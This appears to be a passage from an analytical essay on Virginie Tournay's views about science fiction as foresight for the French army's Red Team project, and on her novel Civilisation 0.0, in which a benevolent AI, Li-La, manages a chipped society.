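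The scenario also doesn't explain why the response has to be military. Michaud reads it as suggesting that states will need to regulate alternative realities for security reasons. A parliament could do that in the 2030s, when there are 2,000 networks and no epidemic. In the published summaries, nobody tries to, and soldiers with six days to evacuate a city are the first to confront the spheres.

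## What Tournay thinks fiction can and cannot anticipate

Tournay does not present the Red Team's stories as predictions. In the interview with Chaudet, she says that writing a novel is not "doing a Nostradamus". She was just as careful in 2021. On 24 October, she gave a talk called *The Untraceable Trace* at Luma's symposium *Realities of Science Fiction I* in Arles. The organisers also filmed an interview with her, *We've thought about what social media might look like in the future*. In its French title, she says only that the team imagined "a possible future" for social networks, probably meaning the safe spheres.

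She still thinks that fiction helps with foresight, and her reasons begin with the weakness of ordinary forecasting.

### Why forecasts have become short

Tournay argues that networks give people endless information but also let a single scandal or minor disturbance, like the beat of a butterfly's wing, upset the whole world beyond repair. Scientific foresight therefore now covers only very short periods, and speculative fiction can complement it by exploring the more distant future.

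Romania's 2024 presidential election is an example of the problem. A candidate whom pollsters had barely noticed won the first round after a burst of support on TikTok, and the constitutional court then annulled the vote. Tournay has since published an article on the election, and *Abécédaire de la guerre des systèmes* (Tasse, Verzeroli and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a reading list on conflict between interdependent systems.

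But the argument proves less than she claims. A small disturbance can ruin a weather forecast for the week after next, but we can still safely predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January. Military planners can likewise predict a good deal about 2045, because every soldier who will be thirty that year has already been born and some of the submarines now under construction will still be in service.

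Fiction can look further ahead than foresight only because it doesn't have to be right. The butterfly effect limits novelists too. If an unforeseeable scandal can change everything by 2035, a novelist knows no more about 2045 than an analyst does.

"Complement" is therefore the important word in Tournay's account. The list by Tasse and colleagues happens to fit this view. It puts a September 2025 podcast on science fiction and strategic anticipation, with Tournay and Colas as guests, under "other", next to Chris Marker's film *La Jetée* and below the foresight guides of the OECD and the European Commission.

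### The cone, and light slower than sound

Tournay describes two limits the team set on its fiction, since writers who don't have to be right could otherwise write anything. One is the cone of plausibility. In *P-Nation*, for example, pirates rebel against compulsory chips. Tournay says nobody can claim this will happen, but no scientific obstacle prevents a state from chipping its population.

This limit excludes less than the word "plausibility" suggests. According to Michaud, the design theorists in the project often used a diagram by Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby that separates probable, plausible and possible futures. A future only has to break no scientific law to count as possible, the weakest of the three, so a France that abolishes its army in 2035 would qualify. The diagram allows nearly any political future but excludes aliens, which Minvielle says the general staff would not have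 paid for anyway.

One story from season 3 shows how close the team came to the limits of plausibility. It features the "engram", a device at the neck that records one person's skills and passes them to others through implants, so that a country could turn civilians into soldiers on demand. Michaud reports that the neuroscientists the team consulted thought this theoretically possible, but a theoretically possible machine may be twenty years away or may never be built.

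Tournay's other limit is that an invented world must make sense by its own rules, even if its common sense has nothing to do with ours. In her example, which is unconnected with the Red Team and far outside the cone, light slows down until sound overtakes it, so people hear words before they see the speaker's lips move. To take her example further, if light travelled at 100 metres a second, a shout from a kilometre away would arrive after about three seconds and the sight of the person shouting after ten. The physics is impossible, but it would follow from this rule that drivers learned to trust their ears, and courts would probably prefer what a witness had heard to what the witness had seen.

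Coherent fiction is useful to an army because readers can infer more than they are told. In *P-Nation*, a person's chip also serves as their identity card and bank account by 2040. Someone without a chip therefore can't easily receive a salary, which gives the pirates a reason to steal besides their anger.

Tournay doesn't mention that a coherent scenario seems more likely than it is. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some estimated the probability of a break alone, and others the probability of a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The details that help readers think through a fictional future have the same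 effect.

### What fiction can show about values

For Tournay, the main limit of fiction is that it can't be refuted as a scientific statement can, because a novel isn't meant to prove that aliens or human goodness exist. She finds this charming in a book, but it makes her uncomfortable in research.

Tournay thinks fiction can show how a society's values might change, for example through characters of different generations who hold opposite views of right and wrong. Researchers have no material for studying this, since they cannot interview the citizens of 2062.

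Tournay gives Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as an example. Political scientists have a field, "transitology", that studies how authoritarian regimes become democracies. Atwood describes the reverse, a liberal democracy that becomes a theocracy, and Tournay says there is still little scientific work on such reversals. She is probably underrating her own discipline, where the decline of democracies has become a common subject over the past decade. But those studies can only describe reversals that have happened, while a novelist can write about a woman who remembers the old regime and a girl who finds the new one normal.

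There is also more data available than Tournay suggests. Young and old people already feel differently about sharing their location, and a survey can measure that difference. Fiction would then supply a hypothesis about how the difference will change, and researchers could test at least the early part of that hypothesis.

Tournay has worked in roughly this way herself. In *Pre-Covid Society is Dead. What Happens Next?*, Tournay (2021) combined "what if" fiction with weak signals (early, faint signs of change), drawing partly on the Red Team's work. She asks how the health emergency might change the way French people live together and their relation to government. She also warns against pursuing a society without risk and argues that people have to accept some unpredictability. This fits the butterfly argument well, though it is slightly odd advice for a defence ministry.

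### How an army could tell whether a story was useful

If nobody can refute a scenario, the ministry needs another way to tell good scenarios from bad ones. Emmanuel Chiva's standard, in Université PSL's announcement of season 2, was "to be surprised and challenged", which is too easy to meet because any story that is odd enough will surprise an officer.

The governor of the Banque de France, François Villeroy de Galhau, suggested bank stress tests as a better comparison at the presentation of season 3. According to Michaud, he pointed out that European banks already use scenarios in these tests. A supervisor who imagines a deep recession is checking whether a bank has enough capital today to survive one, not predicting that it will happen.

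An army can use a story in the same way. Nobody can refute *P-Nation*, but the conclusions an army draws from it can be wrong, and somebody can check them, for example by finding out whether the French navy has a safe way to stop a boat full of families.

Fayet and Férey describe an American exercise that met this standard almost perfectly. In 1997 a team from the National Security Agency broke into all of the Pentagon's networks within four days. The next year the Clinton administration added cyberattacks to its list of potential threats. The result was hard to dispute because the networks already existed. The Red Team's scenarios test forces that France has yet to build, so their results are bound to be easier to dispute.

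Fayet and Férey's general case for such methods is close to Tournay's. They say wargames should test hypotheses and reveal which variables matter, and should not serve strictly as predictions. The benefit comes from bringing different points of view together, which counters wishful thinking and the preference for the status quo. Armies need this more than most institutions because officers have similar training and depend on their superiors for promotion. Fayet and Férey cite a US Army War College study which found that the most highly rated senior officers were also the least inclined to try new ideas.

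Outsiders help with this only while they remain outsiders. One Red Team author told researchers in April 2022, "I speak their language now". Michaud fears that authors who absorb too much military expertise will end up thinking like soldiers.

Another bias that Fayet and Férey list is the tendency to overrate the scenarios with the largest consequences. This counts against the Red Team, because every story it published has enormous consequences. Officers who study scenarios about floating nations may give too little thought to problems such as a shortage of shells.

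In Tournay's division of labour, foresight covers very short periods and fiction starts well beyond them, so neither covers the years in between. Some officials blamed the Red Team for this gap, but Fayet and Férey defend the team, saying its designers never meant it to supply the intermediate steps. They think the ministry should fill the gap with its own foresight.

The ministry could have measured the effect of the stories fairly easily by asking Blue Team officers to list the threats that worried them most before they read a scenario, and again a year later. The US Army's red-teaming handbook, which Fayet and Férey summarise, includes a similar step, in which participants write down their own arguments before any group discussion. If an officer's list had not changed at all, that would show that the scenario had failed, though even a large change would not show that the officer now worried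 about the right things.

### Stories that should not come true

Michaud calls stories meant to prevent what they describe "dysperformative", a play on the philosopher J. L. Austin's term "performative". Austin used it for statements that do something when a person utters them, as "I promise" creates a promise. Michaud argued in earlier work that science fiction can be performative in a looser sense, because people read about an imaginary machine and then build it. The Red Team hopes for the opposite effect, which Michaud describes as undoing something by saying it.

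The idea that science fiction can imagine conflicts in order to prevent them is much older than the Red Team. The NATO Defense College shares this view and traces the practice to George Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), in which a German-speaking country destroys the Royal Navy with "fatal engines" and invades Britain. No such invasion took place, but that does not show that the story prevented one. Likewise, the absence of a pirate nation would not show that the Red Team's scenario had prevented it.

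Chesney's story would have been no easier to judge if the invasion had happened. It might have been a good warning that the government ignored, a lucky guess, or even the source of the enemy's plan. We can therefore learn very little about a dysperformative story's worth from whether it comes true.

A story can prevent something only if it changes a decision, and one can check whether anybody acted on it. The reported change to the aircraft carrier's close protection therefore matters more than any resemblance between a scenario and the news.

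Michaud adds that a scenario's setting, with its invented countries and wars, should stay imaginary, but somebody may well build its technology. H. G. Wells's *The Land Ironclads* (1903), another of the NATO Defense College's examples, fits this pattern. The war in the story remained fiction, but Britain sent tanks into battle in 1916.

The distinction works less well for the stories Tournay worked on. In *P-Nation* the chips produce the rebels, and in *Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold* the safe spheres produce the divided society. If the technology in these stories becomes real, much of the setting is likely to follow.

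Michaud also warns that the method could mislead the general staff or waste its time with too many imaginary risks, and that a story could give ideas to a future dictator. The second danger seems small for the published scenarios, because he found that most of their technologies had already appeared in popular fiction. The risk to the staff is more serious, since an officer has no reason to stop thinking about a story that comes without a probability.

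### An artificial intelligence that people like

*Civilisation 0.0* best illustrates what Tournay means by a change of values. She published the novel before the Red Team began its work, and the army had no part in it. But its premise, a collapse of all digital infrastructure, is also one of her "what if" questions.

In 2062 an artificial intelligence called Li-La is present in everything from road signs to the connections of people's brains. It works to keep the population biologically safe. Most people carry a chip, the e-Guthrie, presumably named after the Guthrie blood test for newborn babies. Doctors introduced the chip for medical reasons, but it now also protects people in transport, measures the effects of urban pollution on them, and records how much energy each citizen consumes so that the authorities can share out electricity fairly during a shortage.

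Most of these people feel freer than their grandparents did. They live longer and in better health, and follow the instructions of their connected devices without difficulty. In the interview with Chaudet, Tournay says their feeling of freedom comes from an objective improvement in their lives, not from brainwashing by the system.

The novel's generations disagree about the chip. The centenarians, whom the novel calls *papelards*, refuse it and see their imperfect bodies as the mark of their freedom. The narrator, Noah, is about fifty, and his generation received the chip only on reaching adulthood. The youngest characters, gendarmes in their twenties, have had it since birth. They cannot see why anyone would drive a car, go to a polling station or open a book, and they cannot imagine freedom without a system that tracks them.

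The novel also shows why such books shouldn't be judged on their accuracy. In it, a 2028 reform lets women become men so that they can have children later in life. This prediction will almost certainly prove wrong, but that won't affect the novel's argument about values.

In Tournay's scenario, society falls into barbarism less than two weeks after the digital infrastructure fails. No study supports that figure, and Tournay doesn't claim otherwise. It can still serve as a stress test, because a government can find out how many days its hospitals and waterworks would keep running without a network.

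Tournay says that the novel does not criticise technology, which she does not consider bad in itself, and that the danger is a society that depends on it at every moment. She also says that putting digital devices into people's bodies changes the nature of a society's resilience without increasing or reducing it. She may mean that Li-La's citizens cope better than we do with illness and shortages and far worse with a blackout, but a society that a single failure can destroy has surely become less resilient in the sense that matters to a defence ministry.

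Life without the network is no better. A community called Olympe has cut itself off from all data and lives with roughly the technology of the early 1980s. It looks harmonious, but its members live in a lie, and its rulers spy on them and suppress their freedom of conscience.

### Surveillance that serves the body

Tournay bases her view of surveillance on the contrast between Li-La and Olympe. In Olympe, spying still means secretly taking information that someone wants to keep private. In Li-La's connected society, the constant collection of biological data reassures people, and the youngest have no concept of spying because they no longer separate private from public life. Tournay asks what spying can mean once collecting intimate data helps hold a society together.

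She sees the beginnings of this today. People know that a company records which series they choose on a streaming platform, but they feel no violation in their "flesh". They let Uber locate them more readily than they would let the state, and she thinks this preference has no real objective basis beyond a historical habit of associating authoritarian rule with governments.

That goes too far. It is reasonable to fear the same data more when the police hold it than when a taxi company does, because the police can arrest people. Tournay's argument would be stronger if she said that the difference is shrinking, because a government can often obtain what a company has collected.

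Her claim that the chip does not remove freedom of choice is also doubtful. The young gendarmes received theirs at birth, and people who refuse the system or tamper with their chips die earlier. The gendarmes may be healthier, and sincere when they say they feel free, but they have nothing to compare their lives with.

Chaudet asks how the novel relates to the work of Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism". Tournay takes the term to mean a general trade in personal data that digital tools make easier and that harms democracies founded on the rule of law. She agrees with Zuboff's approach but assigns no moral responsibility to the technology or even to its use.

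Tournay and Zuboff disagree less about technology than it seems, because Zuboff also argues that the problem is an economic logic rather than the machines. They differ more over how technology is used. Zuboff holds particular companies responsible for what they chose to do with people's data, and hopes democratic laws can restrain them. Tournay is more interested in why people accept the bargain. In her novel, states lose control to the digital giants partly because the giants offer people something they want.

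Tournay calls *Civilisation 0.0* much more pessimistic than Zuboff's work because it leaves its characters no way out. They can live with Li-La and depend on a system that may fail, or live in Olympe under people who lie to them.
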